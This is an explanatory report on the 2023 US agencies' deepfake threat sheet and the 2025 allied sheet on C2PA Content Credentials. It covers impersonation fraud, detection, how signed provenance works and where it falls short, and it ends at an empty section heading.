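# US and Allied Cybersecurity Guidance on Deepfakes and Content Credentials, 2023 and 2025

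## Who issued the two sheets, and what are they about?

*Contextualizing Deepfake Threats to Organizations* and *Content Credentials: Strengthening Multimedia Integrity in the Generative AI Era* are government advisory documents about images, video, audio and text that people make or alter with artificial intelligence. Three US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published the 18-page deepfake sheet on 12 September 2023. It covers the threat from deepfakes, which are media created or edited with machine learning, and what an organisation can do about them. The 25-page Content Credentials sheet, by the NSA and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, came out on 29 January 2025. It deals more narrowly with a way of attaching a signed record of origin to a media file.

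The 2023 sheet focuses on National Security Systems (the government systems that handle classified, military and intelligence information) and the networks of the Department of Defense, its suppliers, and the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. The dangers it ranks highest are damage to an organisation's brand, impersonation of its leaders and finance officers, and fraudulent messages that give attackers access to its networks. It reports only limited signs, at that point, of significant use of deepfakes by state-backed attackers.

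The 2025 sheet is still aimed at defence readers, but it also suggests uses for police forces, archives, museums, research journals and satellite imagery providers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) labels its web edition as being for small and medium businesses, large organisations and government.

### What an information sheet is

CISA, part of the US Department of Homeland Security, describes itself as the nation's cyber defence agency and the national coordinator for critical infrastructure security. Chris Krebs, then its director, said it was formally established in 2018, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet. The NSA is a Defense Department agency best known for intercepting foreign communications, and it is also responsible for protecting National Security Systems.

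A cybersecurity information sheet is a short document in which the NSA, often with other agencies, recommends security practices. The NSA keeps these sheets in a public library alongside its advisories, technical reports and notices of operational risk. Judging by their titles, most of the joint advisories there deal with a particular attacker or campaign, such as Russian phishing of users of Zimbra mail software (July 2026). The joint information sheets give more general advice, such as how to secure Microsoft Exchange servers (October 2025).

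Neither sheet on AI-generated media has legal force. The agencies use "should" and "consider" in their advice, and in the 2025 sheet the NSA and its partners state that they offer only information and guidance, which they expect will need updating. Both sheets are marked TLP:CLEAR, a Traffic Light Protocol label that lets recipients share them without restriction.

Both also carry nearly the same disclaimer that the contents come "as is", without warranty, and that naming a product is not a US government endorsement. The disclaimer matters because the agencies name many products. In 2023 they pointed readers to three sellers of liveness tests, which check that a real person is present on a call. In 2025 they listed cameras, editing programs and image generators that support Content Credentials, including Leica's cameras and OpenAI's DALL·E. "Content Credentials", which appears in the 2025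 sheet's title, is a trademark of Adobe, according to the notice at the back of that sheet. Anyone can use the underlying specification for free, so advising people to adopt it is not the same as advising them to buy from Adobe.

CISA's web alert for the 2023 sheet now appears under the heading "Archived Content", with a notice that the archive holds "outdated information that may not reflect current policy or programs." The notice is generic, and the same heading appears above CISA's September 2020 press release on responding to security incidents. CISA does not say in the notice that any of the sheet's advice was wrong. Archiving the alert also does not withdraw the sheet, which carries no archive mark itself.

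The NSA later removed its press release about the 2025 sheet from its website, though the sheet itself stayed online, according to Edwards (2025) in *NSA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Content Credentials*, a report for the trade outlet Executive Gov. Edwards gives no reason for the removal.

### Who signed which sheet

CISA co-wrote only the 2023 sheet. Neither sheet comes from all five members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

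The NSA led the 2023 work. In its press release, the NSA (2023) described itself as the author, "with contributions from" the FBI and CISA, but the sheet lists all three as authors on equal terms.

Co-sealing means putting an agency's name and seal on a document that another agency led. For example, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* (November 2023), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reports that agencies from 17 other countries agreed to "endorse and co-seal" guidelines the NCSC had developed with CISA. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, in *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), called the same document a British-led product endorsed by 23 agencies. A seal is therefore good evidence that an agency agrees with a text, but not that it wrote any of it. CISA did more than co-seal the 2023 deepfake sheet, since the sheet names it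 as an author.

In 2025 it had neither role. The sheet lists four authoring agencies: the NSA, Britain's NCSC, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the Australian Signals Directorate. The contact details at the back cover only those four. The Canadian Centre's own notice lists the same partners, and Edwards adds that the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center made the American contribution.

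Nine months earlier, in April 2024, that center and a larger group of agencies had issued guidance on deploying AI systems securely. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's (2024) author list for it includes CISA, the FBI and agencies from all five countries.

| Agency | Deepfake threats (September 2023) | Deploying AI systems (April 2024) | Content Credentials (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA (US) | Author | Author | Author |
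| CISA (US) | Author | Author | – |
| FBI (US) | Author | Author | – |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre | – | Author | Author |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | – | Author | Author |
| NCSC (UK) | – | Author | Author |
| NCSC (New Zealand) | – | Author | – |

CISA's absence looks unusual compared with the agencies' other publications at the time. *Who Coordinates U.S. Cyber Defense?* (Canbaz, Otal and colleagues, 2025) mapped which agencies co-authored nine joint advisories issued between November 2024 and August 2025. CISA, the FBI and the NSA formed a tightly knit trio with dense links to the other Five Eyes agencies. The study can't establish how often CISA is absent from information sheets, because its sample is small and includes only advisories.

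Neither the Content Credentials sheet nor the partners' announcements explain CISA's absence. It did not mark a break between the NSA and CISA, which released a joint sheet on memory-safe programming languages in June 2025. CISA was also still publishing AI guidance with partners in 2026, as HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI* records. CISA's web lists don't help explain the absence. In October 2025, the Content Credentials sheet was missing from both CISA's "CISA and Joint-Seal AI Publications" page and its *Partner AI Publications* page, but so was the 2023 sheet, which CISA co-wrote.

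### How the two sheets connect

*Content Credentials: Strengthening Multimedia Integrity in the Generative AI Era*, the 2025 sheet, is a follow-up that "expands on one mitigation strategy" from 2023. That strategy is authentication, which means building evidence of origin into genuine media so that a forgery stands out. In 2023 the NSA, FBI and CISA suggested it mainly for recordings of high-priority people, in a list that also included identity checks, forensic analysis, rehearsals and staff training. *Content Credentials* argues that authentication now concerns everyone, because generative tools can imitate a person from a few examples and sometimes from just one. Candice Rockell Gerstner, an NSA research mathematician, spoke for the agency on both occasions, but CISA did not co-author the 2025 sheet.

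According to the 2023 sheet, several of its recommendations come from a list of best practices drawn up by experts from several US agencies who worked on deepfakes between 2021 and 2022. The sheet cites two reports from the Department of Homeland Security's Public-Private Analytic Exchange Program, *Increasing Threat of Deepfake Identities* and a second-phase report on mitigation measures. The second-phase report dates from October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the sheet's description of the threats is current to 2023 and includes cloned voices and phishing emails written by language models.

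### The terms

Synthetic media is the broadest term. The 2023 sheet uses it for media that is artificially generated or manipulated, including both the computer graphics in a feature film and a forged voice message. The 2025 sheet uses "synthetic" more narrowly, defining it in a footnote as produced or altered by generative AI.

The 2023 sheet defines a deepfake as media created or edited with machine learning. The agencies' examples include a video in which a fabricated Volodymyr Zelenskyy tells Ukrainians to surrender to Russia. A cheap fake (or shallow fake) is media manipulated without machine learning. The agencies give the example of a video slowed down with repeated frames so that the speaker sounds drunk. They note that cheap fakes can often work just as well as deepfakes, so a company that prepared only for AI-generated video would have missed part of the problem.

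Detection means checking finished media for traces of manipulation or AI generation. One detector in the 2023 sheet is FakeCatcher, which Intel introduced in late 2022 to spot fake videos in real time. Such tools are based on the assumption that editing or generating media leaves statistical traces. They typically give an analyst a score or a picture of the suspicious regions to investigate further. The agencies call detection a cat and mouse game because the people who build generators respond quickly once a detection method becomes public.

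Authentication methods build evidence into media when it is captured, created or edited, so that nobody has to search for traces of manipulation afterwards. One example from the 2023 sheet is cryptographic hashing on a device. The camera computes a short code from the file, and any later change to the file produces a different code. Digital watermarks are another example. Authentication covers only media whose makers took part. According to the 2025 sheet, detection will probably stay necessary because some people who make or share media will not disclose where it came from.

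Provenance is the record of where a piece of media came from and how it was changed. The 2025 sheet suggests, for instance, that police attach such a record to crime scene photographs at the camera's sensor to help establish where the evidence came from. It compares provenance information to the nutrition label on food and says that this information cannot tell a viewer whether the content is "true". The record contains claims and the verifiable signature of whoever makes them. A photograph of a staged scene could have a complete and honest provenance record and still mislead viewers.

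### Where C2PA came from

The technical standard behind the 2025 sheet comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, which gives its name both to the group and to the specification it publishes. Two earlier projects led to it. Adobe launched the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019 to push for records of origin in digital media generally. Microsoft and the BBC led Project Origin, which had a more specific worry, disinformation in online news. The two efforts joined forces in 2021 by forming C2PA. (The 2023 sheet is a little careless here. It credits the Adobe-led initiative with developing the coalition and misprints the name as "Content Providence".)

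The Content Authenticity Initiative continued alongside C2PA. C2PA writes the specification, and the initiative promotes it and offers free open-source tools for implementing it. The NSA and its partners reported that by January 2025 the initiative had more than 4,000 members and C2PA more than 200. C2PA's steering committee then included Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and the camera maker Sony alongside the founders, so some of the companies setting the rules for labelling AI-generated images also sold the tools that made them. This work produced Content Credentials, which are cryptographically signed provenance metadata that follows the C2PA specification.

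## What does the 2023 sheet tell organisations to do about deepfakes?

Most of the advice in the 2023 sheet concerns live calls, suspicious files and preparation for an attack, and C2PA plays only a small part in it. The main gap is that the sheet doesn't advise people to hang up and ring the real person on a known number, which is the simplest defence against a fake caller.

### The threats

The NSA, FBI and CISA chose the three most significant threats by their potential impact and risk.

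**Attackers can impersonate executives to damage a brand.** They fake audio or video of a company's leader and spread it on social media before the company can dispute it. The agencies thought international brands were especially exposed because their share prices can react to a fake. Their example of a target is Zelenskyy, a politician rather than an executive. They also cite an AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon, which spread online in May 2023 and briefly unsettled the stock market.

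**Impersonating executives for money.** An attacker poses as a leader or finance officer and orders a payment. The agencies include business email compromise here, in which criminals pose as a trusted contact to get a company to pay them. They call such schemes "far more common in practice". In 2019 criminals used a cloned voice to steal $243,000 from a British energy firm, whose chief executive thought the head of its German parent company was ordering an urgent transfer, The Washington Times (2023) reported.

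Attackers impersonate people with a false face or voice to get into an organisation's networks or a customer's account. Remote job interviews are one route. In 2022, applicants reportedly used synthetic audio and video with stolen personal information, though the sound and picture often did not match.

The agencies also describe two attacks on unnamed companies in May 2023. In one, a product line manager received a WhatsApp invitation to a call with someone claiming to be the chief executive. The voice sounded like the chief executive's, and the picture probably came from an image several years old that showed the executive's home. The agencies don't report what the caller wanted or how the call ended. In the other, the attacker tried to obtain a wire transfer. These cases show that such attacks were possible, but the sheet has no count of incidents or estimate of losses from deepfakes.

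### The recommendations

The agencies first recommend two identity checks for live conversations: liveness tests, because software can now alter a face in real time, and mandatory multi-factor authentication for sensitive calls. The extra factor could be a one-time password or PIN, biometrics, or personal details that the real person would know. Personal details seem the weakest of these, because the fake job applicants already had stolen personal information. The agencies consider the checks especially important for payments.

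For media that already exists, they recommend passive detection. The basic steps are:

1. Copy the file, then hash the original and the copy to confirm that they are identical.
2. Check whether the source is reputable.
3. Run a reverse image search, which can reveal the pictures that someone combined to make a fake.
4. Look and listen for obvious faults, such as feet that don't touch the ground or noise that someone added to hide an edit.
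5. Inspect the metadata, the information stored with the file about how and when someone made it.

More advanced checks use physics. An analyst can test whether shadows, reflections and vanishing points are consistent with a single real scene, and one audio method uses fluid dynamics to detect artificial voices. Analysts can also check for artefacts that editing may leave in a compressed image, but the agencies warn that lossy compression, which shrinks a file by discarding data, destroys much of the forensic evidence. Other tools detect traces of a particular kind of image generator, so they are useful only when the analyst already suspects how the fake was made.

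An organisation can also train a "person of interest" model, a detector that learns the characteristics of one individual. Training can require hours of genuine recordings, which the agencies suggest companies start collecting for their executives. An attacker may need far less material, since some voice-cloning systems need only a few seconds of speech, according to the same sheet.

For the public recordings of senior people, the agencies suggest authentication, through watermarks or the Content Authenticity Initiative's standards.

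The 2023 sheet also advises security teams to plan for the attacks most likely in their industry and run tabletop exercises (discussions of a simulated incident) that include the executives whom attackers may imitate. Teams should report malicious deepfakes to the FBI or, if they work in defence, to the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. All staff should learn how criminals use deepfakes and how to report them.

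An organisation could follow almost all of the sheet's advice without signing any files. The agencies discuss C2PA mainly near the end, under industry partnerships. They describe it as a significant effort and refer readers to its website for the specifications. They also mention the Content Authenticity Initiative's newsletter and Discord channel, and suggest asking social media and networking companies how they preserve provenance.

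### Would the advice have stopped the wire transfer attempt?

In the other case from May 2023, the attacker called an employee on WhatsApp over a poor connection, imitating an executive's voice. The attacker then suggested a Teams meeting, where the screen appeared to show the executive in their office. The connection was bad again, so the attacker switched to text messages and pressed the employee to wire money. The employee became suspicious and ended the conversation.

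The first chance to stop this attack was the WhatsApp call. A company can't easily add a liveness test to an outside app, but the employee could have asked something only the executive would know. A Ferrari executive stopped a similar attack in 2024 by asking about a book, according to ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones*.

The Teams meeting offered a better chance to stop the impostor. If the company had hosted it and required multi-factor authentication, the impostor would have had to get past the login. But the agencies don't say who hosted the meeting, and an attacker hosting it would have controlled who could join. A liveness test might have exposed the fake face. Forensic analysis would probably have struggled with the poor video, and the sheet recommends it for existing recordings, not live calls. Once the conversation moved to text, there was no face or voice to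 examine.

The company could have stopped the fraud most reliably at the payment stage. If it had required the executive to authenticate before any transfer, even a perfect imitation would have failed. The agencies stress verification for financial transactions but don't explain how to do it. They don't mention calling back on a known number or getting a second person's approval.

Training may have helped, though the agencies don't say whether the employee had any. Criminals had impersonated the same executive by text on other occasions, so an internal warning could have prepared staff before the first call. Provenance standards would not have helped, because the employee had no file to check.

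The FBI filled the gap in May 2025, when it told people to agree on a secret word with their family and, if they receive a suspicious call or message, to find the person's number independently and ring it. The independent number matters because a fraudster can supply a second fake voice. In November 2026 US prosecutors announced charges against three people over an alleged $129 million fraud (US Department of Justice, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence*, 2026). In *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*, technology consultant Heaton (2026) describes how a fake executive tells an employee about a confidential deal, then a fake lawyer rings with the bank details. The reported losses include about $11.5 million from a British technology company and nearly $5 million from a Missouri hospital system. No court has convicted the three on these charges, and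 lawyers for one of them deny the allegations.

### How has the judgment about state actors aged?

In 2023 the agencies judged that state-backed attackers made little use of deepfakes, which is now out of date, mainly because of North Korea. They were right to expect synthetic media attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated.

The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (January 2025) reported that North Korean workers had used AI and face-swapping in video job interviews to hide who they were. Some workers in the wider scheme stole their employers' code and held it to ransom. This is close to the access threat in the 2023 sheet, but here a government benefits. According to Fortune, the FBI estimates that the regime earned between hundreds of millions of dollars and $1 billion from the scheme over five years, including income from jobs that workers obtained without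 a deepfake.

North Korean hackers have also staged fake meetings. Digital Watch's *North Korea’s BlueNoroff uses deepfakes in Zoom calls to hack crypto workers* describes a case investigated by the security firm Huntress, in which an employee of a cryptocurrency foundation joined a group call with AI-generated copies of the foundation's executives. *UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering* (Inman and Hernandez, 2026) describes a similar attack investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. The victim reported seeing an apparent deepfake of another company's chief executive, but Mandiant could not recover evidence to confirm it.

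The evidence in Arctic Wolf's *BlueNoroff Uses ClickFix, Fileless PowerShell, and AI-Generated Fake Zoom Meetings* (2026) is stronger because the security firm examined more than 950 files from the attackers' server. The attackers had combined webcam footage stolen from earlier victims with AI-generated images to make new fake meetings. Chief executives and founders made up 45% of the targets the firm identified.

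The impersonation of US officials is weaker evidence of state activity. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) traces the fake texts and AI voice messages back to at least 2023, the year the sheet was published, but does not name a state behind them. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Cyber officials warn Canadians of malicious campaign to impersonate high-profile public figures* (June 2025) gives a similar warning and refers readers to the FBI.

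The North Korean cases also blur the sheet's distinction between criminals and states. These attackers work for a government or have links to one, but money is one of their main aims.

### What do the loss figures show?

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) draws on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. It was the first edition with a section on AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, so its AI figures can't show a trend.

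| Type of fraud in 2025 | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | All losses | AI-related share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | $893 million | $20.9 billion | 4.3% |

These figures include losses from emails and chat messages written with AI, not just deepfakes, and they depend on what victims noticed and reported. The FBI believes that many investment fraud victims don't realise how much AI was involved. The $129 million in the 2026 indictment is more than four times the AI-related business email compromise total for 2025, although the alleged scheme ran from 2024 to 2026 and had victims outside the United States.

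The figures only partly support the agencies' concern about payment fraud. Business email compromise caused very large losses, but victims linked just 1% of them to AI. Financial losses are a poor measure of the harm from employment fraud, because the FBI thinks the usual aim is access to company networks.

Most of the AI-related losses came from investment fraud, which is not one of the sheet's three main threats. It overlaps with executive impersonation because some of these scams use fake videos of chief executives to attract investors. In those cases, members of the public lose the money rather than the executive's company.

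### Does looking for visible flaws still work?

This advice has aged less well, though the FBI still gives it. In its May and December 2025 warnings, the bureau told people to look for distorted hands, inaccurate shadows and lag in a call, but acknowledged that AI-generated content is often difficult to identify and that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one. For remote job interviews, the FBI (2025) suggested asking applicants to wave a hand in front of their face, which may make AI-generated video malfunction. It also recommended meeting them in person where possible.

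A visible flaw is still a good reason for suspicion, but finding none is weak evidence that a person is real. The 2023 sheet is fairly careful about this, treating looking and listening as an early step before more technical tests. A poor connection can also explain away flaws, as in the wire transfer attempt. In the attack that Inman and Hernandez investigated, the hackers used an apparent audio fault as a pretext for telling the victim to run "troubleshooting" commands, which installed malware.

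### Did organisations act on the sheet?

Press coverage mostly summarised the sheet. Two days after publication, the Washington Times repeated the main threats and cases but made some mistakes. It called the Pentagon image a video, and it said fake job applicants had used deepfakes to steal personal information, when the agencies had said that stolen information made the fake applications possible.

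The American Hospital Association shared the *HC3 Joint Sector Alert*, a health sector alert about the sheet, with its members. NASCUS, the association of US state credit union supervisors, published a similar notice with contact details for reporting incidents. Both notices say that threats from synthetic media "have exponentially increased", a phrase that does not appear in the sheet. The shared wording suggests that both reused the same announcement.

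This shows that the sheet reached people in healthcare and finance, but neither body reports that any hospital or credit union changed its payment checks, ran an exercise or bought a detection tool. The FBI co-wrote the sheet but did not include it in the further reading for its May 2025 warning about AI voice messages. It recommended its own earlier fraud warning and two CISA guides to phishing instead.

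## What does the 2025 sheet recommend, and how do Content Credentials work?

The 2025 sheet advises organisations to stop stripping metadata from their media and to prepare to sign their media with Content Credentials. These steps help people check where published photographs, videos and documents came from. They do little against a fake executive on a live call, one of the main threats in the 2023 sheet, because an impostor doesn't have to sign anything.

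The sheet omits the details of secure implementation, so C2PA's own documents are a better guide to how the technology works.

### How a Content Credential works

A Content Credential, or manifest, is a signed record that usually sits inside the media file. C2PA (2025), in *C2PA Content Credentials Explained*, divides it into assertions, a claim and a signature. A camera or editing program creates one in roughly five steps:

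1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file. One of them must list actions, such as "created" or "edited". An AI image generator also has to record that a trained model made the picture.
2. It computes a hash of the file, which will reveal later changes, and stores it as another assertion. The calculation skips the space reserved for the manifest, because the manifest will contain the hash.
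3. It lists the assertions in a claim, with a hash of each one, so that nobody can swap an assertion unnoticed.
4. It signs the claim with a private key. A certificate in the manifest lets other people check the signature.
5. If it is online, it asks a time-stamping authority to confirm when the signature existed. Without that time-stamp, the manifest stops being valid once the certificate expires or its issuer revokes it.

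A validator recomputes the hashes, checks the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on C2PA's trust list. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) defines a "valid" result as one where nobody has tampered with the file or its manifest since signing, and a "trusted" result as one where the certificate's issuer is also on the trust list. A forger with a certificate from an unlisted issuer could get a "valid" result for a manifest full of false statements, so viewers need to look for "trusted".

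The signer has normally been a device or program, not a person, since January 2024, when version 2.0 of the C2PA technical specification stopped using "actor" to mean people and organisations (C2PA, 2026). A photographer can still type in a name, but the software lists it separately from the statements that the signer vouches for. A companion specification, *Identity Assertion* (2024), describes a stronger option, in which a named person can prove control of a digital identity and attach it to the manifest. Content Credentials can answer who, when, where and how, but not why, according to the agencies, although in practice the answer to "who" may be only a make of camera.

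When someone edits a signed file, the editing program adds a new manifest and keeps the old one. The new manifest lists the earlier version as an "ingredient" and records whether that version's credentials passed validation. A viewer can check only the newest hash against the file, because the older hashes match versions the viewer doesn't have. For the earlier history, the viewer relies partly on the editing program's check.

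### Recovering stripped credentials

Social media platforms often remove metadata when they resize a picture. Durable Content Credentials use an invisible watermark and a fingerprint to find that metadata again. The watermark hides an identifier in the picture itself. The fingerprint is a code calculated from the picture's visible features, and it stays similar after resizing.

Both work only if someone has stored a copy of the manifest in an online repository. C2PA's implementation guidance recommends that lookup software use the identifier in the watermark to fetch the manifest. The software should then compare the picture's fingerprint with the one in the manifest, because an attacker could copy a watermark onto a different picture. If there is no watermark, the software can search by fingerprint instead. Those matches are approximate, so C2PA recommends that a person compare the pictures.

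C2PA acknowledges that people can remove or fake some watermarks. A more basic problem is finding the right repository to search. C2PA doesn't require a central one, and in September 2025 its members were still discussing how software should do this.

### Following one photograph

Suppose a photojournalist takes a picture of a protest with a camera that signs its files. A newspaper crops the picture, adds a watermark, signs the result, stores the manifest in a repository and publishes the picture. A social media platform then shrinks it and strips the metadata. A reader sees it there and looks it up with a browser extension.

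| Stage | What a viewer can learn | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The camera signs the file | The file hasn't changed since a particular kind of camera signed it | Whether someone staged the scene, and often who took the picture |
| The newspaper crops it | The editing program recorded a crop and checked the camera's credentials | What the crop removed, unless the manifest includes a thumbnail of the original |
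| The newspaper publishes it | The published file hasn't changed since the newspaper's software signed it | Whether the caption is accurate |
| The platform strips it | Nothing from the file's metadata | Whether the picture ever had credentials |
| The reader looks it up | A similar picture exists, with a signed history | Whether the platform's copy has small changes that the fingerprint missed |

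The lookup gives weaker evidence than the camera's original signature because the shrunken copy no longer matches any signed hash. The reader has to judge whether the two pictures look the same.

Someone could also point a signing camera at a screen showing a fake. The C2PA specification includes a warning code for these "picture-of-picture" attacks, which applies when a depth map doesn't match the scene. But depth maps are optional, so many files won't have one.

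C2PA's guidance also gives an example of deliberate deception. A man takes a woman's old video of civil unrest, replaces her manifest with his own and presents the video as recent. His signature passes as genuine. A news producer becomes suspicious, searches a repository and finds her manifest, with an earlier time-stamp. The search works only because she stored her manifest years before, and nothing in the man's file prompts anyone to look for it.

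### What should organisations do?

The NSA and its partners recommend two steps. The first is to keep metadata unaltered from the moment a file enters the organisation until it leaves, including while suppliers and subcontractors handle it. They admit this may be a significant challenge. This step is still the most useful advice for an organisation that isn't ready to sign its own files, because it keeps other people's credentials intact and doesn't require new cameras.

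Keeping all metadata can conflict with privacy, since it may reveal where someone took a photograph. As a compromise, C2PA suggests that an organisation keep a detailed manifest for internal use and publish a version with some information removed.

The second step is for organisations to join the standards community around C2PA so that they hear about updates to the specification, which changes quickly. C2PA issued version 2.2 four months after the sheet was published and had reached version 2.4 by July 2026.

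Organisations that want to sign their own media should then answer four questions.

Organisations can add credentials at capture, during editing or just before publication. Signing at capture gives the fullest history, but some organisations can't buy cameras that support it. Signing at publication shows only what happened from then on, which may be enough for a company that mainly wants people to recognise its official statements. Organisations also need to decide whether to sign old files and, if so, whether to include those they never published.

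To display Content Credentials, the agencies suggest free JavaScript tools for websites, a Chrome extension, or the Drupal website management system. Visitors can also upload files to a verification site. An extension or a separate site will mostly help people who already want to check.

The agencies recommend keeping originals in secure, preferably read-only storage, with a database that staff can search. If a copy stripped of its Content Credentials appears elsewhere, the organisation can then find the original and its credentials.

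Adding a watermark and a fingerprint can make Content Credentials durable. The agencies mention open-source and commercial watermarks but don't compare how well they survive editing.

### Where do the agencies expect credentials to help?

The agencies suggest five main uses, and most depend on someone signing the material well before a dispute arises.

For forensics, the 2025 sheet proposes signing crime scene photographs and using credentials after a ransomware attack. If a company had signed its files before the breach, it could check whether files that the attackers display as proof of theft are really its own. However, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) concludes that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for legal evidence.

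Archives could record the history of scanned photographs, recordings and government documents. The agencies note that archives need to take special care with known manipulations, such as a famous portrait of Abraham Lincoln and Soviet photographs from which Stalin's censors removed people. A credential could show which archive scanned such a picture, but the scan would still reproduce the manipulation.

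Scientific journals spend a lot of time investigating manipulated images. A microscope that signed its images would make this easier, though laboratories might have to buy new equipment.

Credentials could help AI developers exclude AI-generated files from training data. Models can deteriorate when trained on the output of earlier models, a problem called model collapse. The agencies, citing a 2023 announcement by Adobe, also say that creators can add a "do not train" tag. That advice was already partly out of date because C2PA had removed its training and data mining assertion from the specification in January 2024. A program can still add a custom assertion, but other programs may ignore it.

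Satellite operators could sign their imagery, perhaps through software updates to equipment already in use. The agencies present this as a future possibility.

### Who supported Content Credentials in January 2025?

AI image generators were ahead of cameras and social media, according to the sheet's appendix.

| Type of product | Some working support | No support yet |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and phones | Leica; Sony, for licensed photojournalists; Truepic's phone software, for its customers; Samsung's Galaxy S25, due in February 2025 | Canon, Fujifilm, Nikon |
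| Editing and metadata software | Adobe Photoshop and Lightroom; Photo Mechanic, as a demo; ExifTool, which detects credentials but can't verify them | Exiv2 |
| AI generators | OpenAI's DALL·E and Sora, Microsoft's Bing, Adobe Firefly | None listed |
| Online platforms | LinkedIn | Facebook and Google |
| Image libraries | Adobe Stock | Shutterstock |

The agencies' main argument was that genuine media should carry evidence of its origin, but most photographers couldn't yet sign a picture at capture. The table may slightly understate Google's support, since the sheet also cites an October 2024 news report that YouTube was introducing a "captured with a camera" label based on Content Credentials. The agencies expected the list to change quickly.

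### What limits do the agencies admit?

The 2025 sheet acknowledges several limits of Content Credentials. Provenance can't establish that a picture is true, and signing is generally voluntary, so a deceptive creator can leave credentials out. Credentials can't stop someone from deleting a file from an archive. Support for text was the least tested, partly because text often has no file-level metadata to hold a manifest.

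The sheet also describes an early security flaw that let people sign media with certificates they had issued to themselves, which validators accepted as coming from a trusted source. C2PA fixed this by checking certificates against a list of known ones. That list was still interim when the agencies published the sheet. C2PA began running its official trust list through a public conformance programme in June 2025.

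Because of these limits, the agencies recommend combining provenance with detection, education and policy. Detection covers media that nobody signed, education helps people interpret what they see, and laws can require disclosure. The agencies cite the EU AI Act as an example, which requires transparency from AI providers and users.

Parsons and Rosenthol (2024) had presented the sheet's four "pillars" five months earlier in slides about C2PA. C2PA later counted the sheet among the independent reviews of its specifications, which is generous because the agencies explain and promote the standard but report no security tests of their own.

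### Will 90% of online content be synthetic by 2027?

The sheet gives little support for the prediction that up to 90% of online content will be at least partly synthetic by 2027. The agencies attribute it to "thought leaders and experts in generative AI" but don't name them or explain how anyone calculated the figure. They cite only a 2024 Interpol report on synthetic media for it.

The wording also makes the forecast very hard to test. "Up to 90%" would be consistent with 20%, and "at least in part" could cover both a fabricated video and a real photograph with an AI-edited sky. The agencies don't say whether they are counting files, views or something else. In their conclusion, they drop these qualifications and tell organisations to prepare for a future of "mostly synthetic media". The case for signing doesn't depend on the 90% figure, because a single convincing fake can harm a company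 even if nearly everything else online is genuine.

### Does missing metadata make a file suspicious?

In their 2023 sheet, the NSA, FBI and CISA treated intact metadata as a sign of authenticity. But in the 2025 sheet, the NSA and its new partners warned that missing provenance information "should not automatically make media less trustworthy". A creator may leave it out for privacy or commercial reasons, or because the equipment doesn't support it. Still, the agencies expected that once credentials became common, the public might distrust media without them.

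The 2025 position is better. Ordinary metadata, such as a camera model and date, is easy to rewrite, so it is only weak evidence that a file is genuine. Signed metadata is much stronger evidence, but its absence means little while many devices can't sign files and platforms strip the signed metadata that other devices add. Its absence matters mainly when a file supposedly comes from an organisation known to sign everything it publishes, and even then the sensible next step is to look for the original on the organisation's website.

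Public distrust of unsigned media could also help liars. The agencies warn of the "liar's dividend", in which people exploit general doubt to dismiss genuine recordings. Someone caught on video by an old phone could cite the missing credentials to dismiss the recording.

C2PA now encourages some of this suspicion in its July 2026 deployment guidance, which tells readers to treat content with "missing or invalid" credentials cautiously. But missing and invalid credentials deserve different responses, because invalid ones can mean that someone changed the file after signing, while missing ones may mean only that a platform resized it.

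### Do credentials fit the main threat?

The 2025 sheet repeats the 2023 warnings about impersonation, but Content Credentials address only part of that threat. They can help with fake public statements. If a company consistently signs its chief executive's videos, journalists and investors have a reason to doubt an unsigned one, provided they know about the practice and check for the signature.

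By contrast, an employee on a video call with a fake executive, or on the phone with a cloned voice, doesn't expect a signed feed, so nothing seems to be missing. Credentials would help only if the company told staff to expect them and to refuse requests that came without them.

In February, after the sheet was published, C2PA (2026) announced that version 2.3 of the specification supported live video for broadcasting and streaming. A stream consists of short segments, and the specification offers two ways to sign them. According to documentation from SVTA, a streaming industry group, each segment can carry its own full manifest, or the manifest and signing keys can come at the start, with only a small signed message in each later segment. Segments also have sequence numbers, which should help a validator detect removed or reordered segments.

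This is useful for checking a news broadcast, but it doesn't cover WebRTC, the usual technology for video calls in a web browser. IBC's *Open Source C2PA live-streaming ingestion with WebRTC using Digitally Signed Content* (2026), the abstract for a September trade show talk, explains that C2PA's live video method works only with certain streaming file formats. The speaker, Andoni Morales Alastruey of the software company Fluendo, proposed putting signatures directly into the video data so that they would also work over WebRTC. He planned to demonstrate this with a live feed sent through a streaming server, not a conversation between two people.

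Even if calling apps adopted such a system, an impostor could join without credentials or use a voice call instead. Irdeto, which sells security for video streaming, notes that players without C2PA support safely ignore the signatures. That makes the system easier to introduce, but viewers using those players get no warning when a signature is missing.

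## How was the advice on Content Credentials received, and has it held up?

The agencies' advice to preserve metadata has held up better than their suggestion that police and archives could use Content Credentials to support evidence. In 2026 security researchers found that validators can accept a signature even after a camera maker has revoked the certificate behind it. They also found that some unaltered signed files fail validation within a year.

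### Who took up the advice?

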